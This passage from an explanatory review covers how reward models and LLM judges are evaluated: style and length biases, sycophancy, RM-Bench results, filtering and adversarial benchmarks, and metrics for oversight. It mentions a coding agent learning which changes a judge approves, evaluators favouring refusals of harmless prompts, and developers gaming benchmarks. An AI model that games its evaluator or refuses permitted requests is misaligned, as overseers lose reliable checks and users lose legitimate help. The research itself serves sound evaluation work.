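Skywork would lead 87% to 58% with c = 0.05, but SOLAR would lead 67% to 55% with c = 0.8. SOLAR trails Skywork by 7 points when the styles match, so its high Hard score doesn't make it the better judge of content.

### Testing the models of reliance

The Normal scores can also be used to test the override and additive models. Skywork's observed Normal accuracy is 74.7%. When fitted to its Easy and Hard scores, the override model with a coin toss on ties predicts 67.8%, halfway between those scores, and the judgment-first version predicts the same. The additive model predicts 71.6%, which is closer but still 3 points too low. An override model that uses its judgment on ties predicts 80.9%, which is too high.

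A single average over four very different domains is a crude test. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give separate scores for a reward model that they trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which allows a finer one:

| Domain | Easy | Hard | Normal: halfway prediction | Normal: additive prediction | Normal: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 29.9% | 60.2% | 65.2% | 73.2% |
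| Maths | 88.7% | 21.4% | 55.1% | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| Code | 73.0% | 29.1% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| Safety: should answer | 96.3% | 74.9% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| Safety: should refuse | 99.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

The additive model does better than the halfway prediction in every domain, but its predictions are always a little low, and in chat they are 8 points low. This is likely in part because the model assumes that style has the same effect on every item. If headings instead sway the evaluator strongly on some items and hardly at all on others, the variation pulls the Easy and Hard scores towards 50% but does not change the Normal score. A model fitted to Easy and Hard accuracy would then underestimate how well the evaluator judges content.

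The table also shows why Hard accuracy should be read alongside Normal accuracy. The Gemma model's Hard scores in chat and code are almost identical, at 29.9% and 29.1%. But when the styles match, it is right 73% of the time in chat and only 52% in code, barely better than guessing. This suggests that in chat it can often detect the error, but style outweighs the error on Hard pairs. A developer who removed its bias toward elaborate answers would get a fairly good judge of chat but not a usable judge of code.

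### Stronger reward models

Scores on RM-Bench rose substantially within a year. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People labelled a small part of the data under strict rules, and language models labelled much of the rest, guided by similar human-labelled pairs. In the early rounds, the researchers also searched for new pairs that resembled those the current reward model got wrong.

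| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Cue gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, more data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

All but the last were trained on the same 26 million pairs. The last also used pairs that the selection process had discarded, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

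Easy accuracy hardly changes as the Qwen models get larger, while Hard accuracy rises by 15 points. On a benchmark with c = 0.05 and no neutral items, the smallest Qwen model would score 88.5% and the largest 90.8%. A developer who saw only these scores might reasonably choose the smallest model because it is cheaper.

Good data alone evidently isn't enough. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models were trained on the same pairs, but Llama scored 16 points higher on Hard.

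Comparisons between papers need some caution. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 50.7% on Hard in the original RM-Bench results and 62.8% in the Skywork-Reward-V2 results. The 12.1-point difference may come from how the researchers ran the model, and it is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

### Lowering style bias without new data

Two studies from 2026 tried to reduce reliance on style with the data and models that developers already have. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, did so without retraining. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and identified features that respond to Markdown by comparing 500 responses with copies that had the same words but no formatting. Switching off ten such features raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

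Wang and colleagues instead reweighted the training pairs. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 pairs would change the reward model's errors on Easy, Normal and Hard items. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and recorded which errors tended to rise and fall together. They then chose weights that should make the model worse on Easy items and better on Hard ones, and retrained it. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

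| | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 |

The figures are averages over five training runs, and rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the overall score. The cue gap fell from 45 points to 17, but the Normal score didn't rise, so the model got no better at judging content. It mostly gained accuracy on one kind of item and lost it on the other. On a benchmark without neutral items, the new model would beat the old one only if c were above about 0.50, which might happen once a developer trains a policy on the scores. By contrast, the best Skywork-Reward-V2 models beat their 2024 predecessor on all three kinds of item.

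The averages also hide large differences between domains. In chat, the intervention worked almost exactly as intended. Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, which closed the gap, while Normal accuracy rose by a point. In code, all three scores changed by at most a point.

The method overcorrected on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy items and from 92.2% to 75.4% on Normal items. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Training on these pairs discourages needless refusals, but it also rewards length, so the method gave the pairs low or negative weights. When the researchers reset those weights to 1, the loss on Easy items shrank from 44 points to 13, and the overall gain on Hard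 items stayed the same.

A second version of the method set separate targets for each domain. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and largely avoided the collapse, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. No setting seems to remove the bias without lowering scores elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. The weights carried over to other models in the Gemma 2 family, where Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points.

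### Cues that the benchmark doesn't cross

A small gap on RM-Bench suggests that a reward model relies little on length or Markdown, the cues that the benchmark varies independently of correctness. It is weak evidence about other cues. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found biases in all of them.

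Their uncertainty test uses the same logic as RM-Bench with a different cue. They took factual and reasoning questions, put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer, and left the wrong answer confident. The reward models' accuracy fell by about 23% on average. Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a direct correct answer is arguably better than a hedged one, but it shouldn't be large enough to make a confident wrong answer score higher than a hedged correct one.

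To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The Llama-based Skywork model did so in 31% of cases, although it scores 86.5% on RM-Bench's Hard items.

The reward models also favoured certain positions in lists of options, with preferences that differed by 2% to 28% depending on the model. Finally, they gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. This effect was weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

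A small gap on RM-Bench doesn't rule out bias, even for length. Using school maths problems, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a wordier version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older reward model favoured the wordy version, but several newer ones were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and may have overcorrected.

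This may be consistent with the RM-Bench results, where the same series still does better when the right answer is the more elaborate one. The longer answers in RM-Bench contain more information, whereas the longer maths answers mostly add words. "Length" is probably several cues, and a reward model can reward one kind of length and penalise another.

Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to a bias and subtracted it. This reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and in most models for position, while lowering RewardBench 2 scores by less than a point. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. An evaluator should agree with a user who is right, so this cue is much harder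 to separate from the content than a heading is.

### When rewriting changes the content

The strongest reason to doubt RM-Bench's scores is that its rewritten answers may differ in more than style. Its concise chat answers average only 40 tokens, about a ninth of the length of the detailed ones, and an answer can't be shortened that much without losing content. A typical Hard item in chat therefore compares a correct summary with a long, informative answer that contains an error. Many readers would prefer the correct summary, but someone who needed the detail might prefer the longer answer, especially if the error were minor.

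A summary might also leave out the error. If GPT-4o put a false date into a long answer about a composer and then dropped the date from the summary, the "wrong" concise answer would contain nothing false. An evaluator that preferred it to the right concise answer would lose a point unfairly. The annotator checks that Liu and colleagues describe took place before GPT-4o wrote the summaries, so those checks wouldn't have caught this problem.

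GPT-4o probably cut some of the text when it removed Markdown from the safety answers, even though the researchers asked it to leave the content alone. The plain answers are less than half as long as the Markdown versions, and asterisks and heading marks can hardly account for that. Sun and colleagues took more care when they made their 500 pairs. They told the model to delete only the formatting marks, used a program to confirm that none remained, and read 50 pairs to check that the meaning hadn't changed.

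An evaluator could also score 64% on the safety items by always preferring a refusal, which would get all 284 harmful prompts right and all 157 harmless ones wrong. Reporting separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts exposes this. The collapse that Wang and colleagues found would have been much harder to see in a combined safety score.

None of this eliminates the large gaps of 2024, but an evaluator with perfect judgment might not score 100% on Hard or have a cue gap of exactly zero. Here too, having people answer a sample of the items would show what score to expect.

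### When one cue is harder to read

Computer vision researchers have used conflict items for years. Robert Geirhos and colleagues built a set of images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. A model that answers "bear" has followed the shape, and one that answers "clock" has followed the texture. A model's shape bias is its number of shape answers divided by its total number of shape and texture answers.

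*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this number is hard to interpret because the two cues aren't equally easy to recognize. When models could choose from all their usual labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. They may prefer texture, or blending the images may have spoiled the shapes. People had more trouble with texture. In a study with 88 participants, they agreed much less on the texture than on the shape (0.29 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

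The ratio also doesn't show how well a model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

Language benchmarks have a similar imbalance, because a heading is easier to detect than a faulty step in a proof. When an evaluator picks the well-formatted wrong proof, it may have detected the error but given more weight to the formatting, or it may have failed to detect the error. The Gemma model's results in code look like the second case. GPT-4o's rewriting changed the code answers relatively little, from about 500 tokens in the concise version to 660 with Markdown, but Easy and Hard accuracy still differed by 44 points. The model could barely tell right code from wrong, so it had little besides style on which to base its choices.

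Kim and colleagues responded by testing each cue separately, with images that contain only a clear shape or only a clear texture. RM-Bench already does half of this, because its Normal items test whether an evaluator can find the error when style doesn't help. A test of style alone would compare plain and Markdown versions of the same correct answer and record how often the evaluator prefers the Markdown one. The benchmark already contains the responses needed for this test.

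## Filtering items and collecting adversarial ones

Researchers have to know the cue to rewrite a pair so that it points the wrong way. They can raise the conflict share without knowing the cue by deleting items that a simple classifier classifies easily or by collecting items that an existing model gets wrong.

For a known cue, the effect of deletion is easy to calculate. If researchers delete a share r of the cue-consistent items and keep all the conflict items, the conflict share rises from c to

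c′ = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − r))

In the benchmark of 1,000 items with c = 0.05, deleting 900 of the 950 cue-consistent items leaves 50 of each kind, so c′ = 0.5. Evaluator X's headline accuracy falls from 95.1% to about 69%, as it did with reweighting. Filtering is a form of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

### AFLite

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known filter, AFLite, to clean a large set of Winograd problems. These test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. For example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of problems like these, and other workers checked them.

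Twins rule out many simple cues, but not all. In one problem, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A model can solve this by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loves. (It is debatable whether this is a shortcut or just common sense.) AFLite deletes predictable problems without anyone having to describe the pattern:

1. Fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, then discard those. Use the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 or so into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers.
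2. Train 64 linear classifiers to predict the right option from the embedding, each on a different random 10,000 problems. Each classifier then predicts the answers to the problems it didn't train on.
3. Give each problem a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right. If 50 classifiers predicted a problem's answer and 45 were right, the score is 0.9.
4. Delete the 500 most predictable problems, as long as they score at least 0.75.
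5. Repeat until fewer than 500 problems reach 0.75 or fewer than 10,000 problems remain.

This left 12,282 problems. RoBERTa got 79.1% of the filtered test problems right and people got 94.0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues don't give RoBERTa's score on an unfiltered test set, so these figures don't show how much the filter lowered it.

Some of their other results suggest that the filter deleted useful material. On the filtered test, RoBERTa performed at chance after training on only the 9,248 filtered training problems, but scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 problems from the full collection. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the deleted problems that also worked on problems the filter had kept. The filter also broke up twins, leaving about a third of the remaining problems without their twins.

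Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, measured the fall directly on the inference data set SNLI. They filtered it three times, using embeddings from a different model each time, and trained and tested models on what was left:

| | Full data | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
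| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The strictest filter cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000. Training on a random subset of that size lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 4 points, so the smaller training set explains little of its 30-point fall. But human accuracy also fell by 10 points, which means the filter removed some items that were simply easy. It didn't remove every cue either, since a model given only the hypothesis still gets 48.5% right, compared with about a third for guessing.

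Better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts comes from HANS, the inference test built from sentences on which word-overlap shortcuts fail. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more mildly filtered version of SNLI, with 182,000 items, and tested it on the conflict items in HANS. Its accuracy was 94%, 46% and 39% for the three shortcuts, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% when trained on the full data. Training on 182,000 random items gave 57%, 20% and 14%. The filtering did not use HANS, so it must have shifted the training data away from these shortcuts.

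### Audit-Prune

AFLite's embeddings contain whatever the language model knows, so a high predictability score may reflect a shortcut or real understanding. Namjoo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with Audit-Prune, which filters on the same six surface features as their audit of TruthfulQA. It gives each pair i the score

b_i = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}|, counting only features where Δz_{i,f} has the same sign as the benchmark's average difference

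Here Δz_{i,f} is the difference between the correct and incorrect answers on feature f, in standard deviations, and β_f is that feature's weight in the classifier. For example, suppose negation has a weight of 0.8 and word count 0.1, and correct answers tend to have more of both. If a correct answer has 2 standard deviations more negation than the incorrect one but fewer words, the pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it has less negation and fewer words, the pair scores zero on these two features. This second pair is a conflict item for both cues, and Audit-Prune would delete it last.

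The algorithm deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and recalculates the scores. It repeats this until the classifier's AUC falls to a chosen threshold (guessing gives 0.5). Then it rechecks the deleted pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC back above the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.53, this reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476, of which the add-back step accounted for 89. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and its accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. Without refitting, a version that scored the pairs only once could not get the AUC below 0.583.

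Models rank in much the same order on the filtered set as on the full one. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.915. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so Audit-Prune may have changed the ranking slightly more than random deletion would. But a high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because the models range from the tiny distilgpt2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and every pair in the filtered set is also in the full one.

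Namjoo and colleagues also ran AFLite on TruthfulQA until 476 pairs remained, which left an AUC of 0.603 on the six features and a rank correlation of 0.951. Audit-Prune's better result on these features is unsurprising because it targets them. AFLite may have removed other cues that the six features can't detect, which this comparison wouldn't show.

A more independent test used the 131 questions on which the cues point the wrong way. After the researchers retrained their truth classifiers on the filtered pairs, the accuracy of the one based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 27% to 45% on these questions, while training on random subsets of the same size gave 24%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly, and none changed significantly on ordinary questions. But the classifier that uses only the six features still got all 131 questions wrong, so the little signal left in the filtered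 set must still point the same way as before.

Filtering also changed the mix of topics. It kept 14 of the 16 pairs on misquotations but only 6 of 22 on superstitions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, and every category did keep at least one pair. A truthful answer about a superstition is often a denial, so a filter that targets negation will delete many superstition questions.

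### Collecting items that a model gets wrong

Researchers can also look for conflict items as they write a benchmark. For Adversarial NLI, an inference benchmark from 2020, crowd workers wrote items while a model such as BERT or RoBERTa tried to answer them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that the workers saw immediately whether the model had failed and had an incentive to make it fail. On Dynabench, a platform launched in 2020, people keep writing new items against current models.

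The resulting items are much harder. Le Bras and colleagues report that RoBERTa, which scored 92.6% on SNLI, scored between 48% and 59% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, even after training on each round's data. The items also seem to contain fewer surface cues. Namjoo and colleagues' six features reach an AUC of 0.559 on them, compared with 0.591 on SNLI and 0.641 on MultiNLI.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this process for LLM judges. It started with a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrote the worse responses in RewardBench to appeal to one of these biases while trying to keep the answer wrong. A smaller judge then compared the responses and explained its verdicts. When the judge was wrong, the large model used the explanation to suggest a new bias that might be responsible.

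A judge's explanations are an unreliable guide to its reasons, but Lai and colleagues used them only to suggest possible biases. They then tested each suggested bias on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of responses to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. One response in each pair is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. They added a bias to the list if rewriting the wrong responses to appeal to it raised the judge's error rate at all.

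A bias could pass this test with a very small effect. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" passed because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three verdicts. Most of the other biases on that judge's list had larger effects, up to about 10 percentage points, but several, such as "elaboration bias" and "explanation bias", seem to describe the same preference for detail.

The researchers then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They rewrote the wrong response in each JudgeBench pair in ten ways, each appealing to a different bias, which gave 6,200 pairs. They kept the 1,341 that the judge Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders. Human annotators checked these and removed 163 in which the two responses gave the same answer, leaving 1,178.

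| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Accuracy on JudgeBench-Pro | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 25.3% | −38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.6% | 32.5% | −30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 72.6% | 44.0% | −28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.6% | 52.5% | −24.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 88.1% | 79.6% | −8.5 |

The average drop is 25.9 points. None of these models was used for filtering, and the ten biases came from a small judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so weaknesses carry over between model families. GPT-4o scored 25%, while random guessing would score about 50%, so it must have been following something in the rewritten responses.

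But the 25.9-point drop doesn't measure how often these biases mislead a judge, because the filter kept only about a fifth of the rewritten pairs. When Lai and colleagues tested seven smaller judges on unfiltered rewrites, the error rate rose by 6.9 points on average. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judges were different and each faced its own list of biases. Still, much of the drop probably comes from selecting the pairs that fooled Qwen3-32B.

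It is also unclear how many separate biases are involved. On RewardBench, rewriting raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten responses back to their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. They take the remaining 3-point increase as evidence that length isn't the main cause. The result could equally mean that length explains most of the effect, although cutting off the end of a response can damage it in other ways. Length matters less in JudgeBench-Pro, where the rewritten responses are only 8.4% longer than the originals.

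Adversarial pairs can also be useful for training. Lai and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a standard set of preferences, and its error rate on RewardBench rose from 14.3% to 20.6%. With biased rewrites of the worse responses, the rate fell to 13.3%. The improvement was mainly in reasoning, but errors on safety items still rose from 13.6% to 20.2%.

### Models related to the adversary

A benchmark made of one model's failures is biased against that model and others that make the same mistakes. Suppose model A gets 90% of 1,000 items right and researchers keep only the 100 it got wrong. Model D makes 50 mistakes on the original items, all among those 100, so it scores 50% on the new benchmark. Model C makes 200 mistakes spread evenly over the original items, so it gets about 20 of the 100 wrong and scores about 80%. C scores higher than D even though it made four times as many mistakes on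 the original items.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that choosing items because an adversary model gets them wrong rewards developers for building models that differ from the adversary without being better. A developer could even avoid the adversary's training data on purpose, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

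The SNLI results show a milder version of the problem. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on the full data. The lead grows to 9.6 points when the filter uses BERT's embeddings, and to 5.6 when it uses RoBERTa's. Phang and colleagues studied this more systematically, using 18 models in turn to filter the test items of four data sets. The ranking of the models changed with the filter, and a model did much worse when it and the filtering model came from the same pretrained model.

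Some of this instability is noise. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI items. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and chance is about 33%. When scores are this close together, a few lucky guesses can change a model's rank. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, but it doesn't make the filtered benchmark any more useful for ranking models.

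Researchers can reduce the unfairness by using adversaries from several model families and leaving those models out of the ranking, or by selecting items without regard to judges' errors. The 245 hard items on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.7% are ones that at least one of the seven judges under test had got wrong. Li and colleagues recognised that this was circular, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro make both responses harder to judge and built a second set of 139 items without looking at any judge's errors. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the seven judges, so this set isn't entirely neutral either.

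### Mislabelled and ambiguous items

A model also "fails" an item when its answer is right and the label is wrong, so a filter that keeps failed items also collects labelling errors. Splitting items by cue has a similar effect when conflict items are rare.

JudgeBench-Pro gives some idea of the size of this problem. In three sets of rewritten JudgeBench pairs, a model-based check found that 8.5% of the supposedly wrong responses gave the same answer as the correct one. Among the pairs that fooled Qwen3-32B, the annotators found that 12.2% had this flaw. The two checks used different methods, but an increase is expected, since a judge can only guess between two correct answers.

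The annotators removed those pairs, and their agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. For code and open-ended questions, they also relied on a consensus of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Two of these models are among the five judges that Lai and colleagues tested, so this may have slightly favoured those two.

Ambiguous items are harder to fix, because relabelling doesn't produce a clear answer. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say it doesn't, but some officials have argued that it does. They cite a study that found significant ambiguity in about 20% of the items in several inference data sets. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite keeps a disproportionate number of items on which annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depend on the most contentious labels. A simple accuracy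 score may be misleading for such items, even if their labels aren't wrong.

### What a filtered score measures

An unfiltered benchmark can estimate how often an evaluator will be right on similar material, but one filtered to items that Qwen3-32B got wrong can't, because nobody will use the evaluator only on such items. Bowman and Dahl object more broadly that filtering hides abilities a benchmark ought to measure. If the adversary already performs well on a skill, the filter deletes the items that test it, and the benchmark can't show that a later model has lost that skill. They would rather researchers design better items, label them more carefully and collect more of them.

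They do accept that easy benchmarks have a serious weakness. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes roughly a hundred times as many, even though both remove 5% of the errors. Harder items are therefore valuable, and filtering is an easy way to get them.

One compromise is to report both scores. The unfiltered score estimates performance on ordinary material, and the filtered score tests whether the evaluator still works when the usual cues don't help. Bowman and Dahl also see a place for occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool. These contests treat the systems more equally than a fixed set of items that one model got wrong.

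### Reversed cues

If researchers delete too many cue-consistent items, an evaluator can score well by choosing against the cue. In the 1,000-item benchmark, deleting 940 of the 950 cue-consistent items leaves 10 of them and 50 conflict items. An evaluator that always chooses against the cue then scores 83%.

Something similar happened in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a benchmark meant to penalise models that memorise common answers. Its makers split an existing data set so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test items. Suppose that "yes" is right for 90% of "Is there a ..." questions in training but only 10% in the test. A model that learns the usual answer and gives the opposite would score 90% on these questions without looking at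 the picture.

Developers who know how the test differs from the training data can exploit that knowledge. The paper reports that almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed to do well on its test set. It calls this a striking example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

JudgeBench-Pro can be exploited in a similar way. Lai and colleagues added the appealing features only to wrong responses, so a judge that learned to penalize those features would do well without checking any answers. Always choosing the opposite of GPT-4o's verdict would score about 75%. A matching set with the same features added to the correct responses would expose this strategy, because a judge that only penalizes the features would fail on it.

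AFLite can also delete too many items, because it removes those its classifiers get right and keeps those they consistently get wrong. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be why some weak models scored below chance after filtering with a weak adversary. Audit-Prune has some protection against this because its threshold is slightly above 0.5. Researchers using any filter can check for the problem by retraining a simple classifier on the original data and testing it on the items that remain. If it scores well below chance, they have deleted too much.

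### Choosing between filtering and reweighting

When researchers know the cue and can sort every item by it, reweighting is usually better than filtering because it uses all the data. With c = 0.05 and a target of 0.5, reweighting the 1,000 items gives an effective sample size of about 190, while filtering leaves 100. Evaluator Y's score has a standard error of 2.4 points with reweighting and 3.2 with filtering. Reweighting also lets readers choose another target later, which they can't do after filtering unless the removed items were kept.

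Filtering sometimes loses almost no precision. For X, the standard error is 3.5 points with reweighting and 3.6 with filtering, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 conflict items that both methods keep. If human experts have to grade each item, or each item is a long coding task, a filtered set that costs a tenth as much to run may be the better choice.

Filtering has a clearer advantage over reweighting when nobody knows what the cue is, or when the signal is spread over many weak features. Reweighting by six binary features would require estimating accuracy for 64 kinds of item, many with almost no examples in the benchmark. Researchers can also discover cues by running a filter such as AFLite and reading the items it deletes. If they recognise the pattern, they can then reweight the full benchmark.

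Deletion can also work better in training. Le Bras and colleagues cite Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who recommend training on fewer majority-group examples instead of giving more weight to minority-group ones. A large model can memorise a few heavily weighted conflict items and still use the shortcut everywhere else.

Filtering, like reweighting, can't help when c = 0, as with the box cue in RewardBench's maths section.

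## Which accuracy figures to report for oversight

Researchers have proposed several figures: one averaged score, accuracy by condition, accuracy on the worst group, and results on the outputs of an optimised policy. Each has a good use, but the averaged score is the least helpful for oversight. One number per judge can be enough for a researcher choosing the best of ten judges for an experiment, but a firm deciding whether a judge may approve code changes overnight needs to know how often the judge will approve a bad change, including after the coding agent has learned which changes the judge tends to approve.

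### One averaged score

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the best case for a single score. They consider a judge that labels responses one at a time, for example as violating a safety policy or not, so that researchers can compare how often different models violate it. Suppose the judge flags a share TPR of the real violations and a share FPR of the harmless responses. If one model's true violation rate is Δx higher than another's, the judge will measure a difference of

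Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. With J = 0.6, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 6. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on violations and its accuracy on harmless responses. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. It doesn't depend on how many violations the test set contains.

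Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked five models in 75.2% of the choices, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates at random from 0 to 1, so many of the simulated judges were worse than any that people would use. The formula is the stronger argument, though it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model.

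An average can also hide errors that point in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models 2,123 pairs of sentences, one continuing a short text with a stereotype and the other contradicting the stereotype. A reward model from the Skywork series favoured the anti-stereotypical sentence in 49% of pairs, which looks almost perfectly neutral. (They report log-odds, which are converted to percentages here.)

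| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Favoured the anti-stereotypical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The model leaned towards stereotypes about gender and profession and away from those about race, and the two tendencies cancelled out. Changing the mix of pairs could have made the same model look biased in either direction. The result for religion, based on only 78 pairs, is compatible with no preference.

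### A profile by condition

Li and colleagues propose reporting eight figures for a judge. Four measure its accuracy by the type of error in the worse answer, and three measure its accuracy by how the answers look. The eighth is the share of correct verdicts for which the judge's written reasons identify the actual error.

They tested seven judges on six benchmarks, but only their own benchmark, JudgeReva-Standard, supports all eight conditions directly. It has 2,092 questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one in which GPT-4o inserted one error. GPT-4o also rewrote the pairs in a more polished style, and separately padded the wrong answers to about twice their length.

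For style, length and position, a judge gets credit only if it is right on both versions of a pair. Li and colleagues chose this rule because a judge that is wrong both times is consistent but useless. A judge that always picks the first answer is right 50% of the time averaged over both orders, but it scores zero for position. GPT-4o-mini scored 14.8% on the hard items, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

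Most judges scored above 90% under most conditions on the full benchmark, so the differences appear mainly on a subset of 245 hard items:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Reversed logic | 86.7% | 65.6% |
| Overclaim (missing hedge) | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| Omission (missing qualification) | 59.2% | 70.5% |
| Right in both styles | 84.7% | 71.8% |
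| Right at both lengths | 84.7% | 69.0% |
| Right in both orders | 86.0% | 73.4% |
| Reasons identify the error | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet's overall lead depends partly on the mix of errors. Invented facts make up 62% of these items and omissions only 16%. If omissions made up about 42% of the items and the other three error types split the rest equally, the two judges would tie. A firm that reviews legal summaries, where a missing exception can be the whole problem, might therefore prefer the cheaper model.

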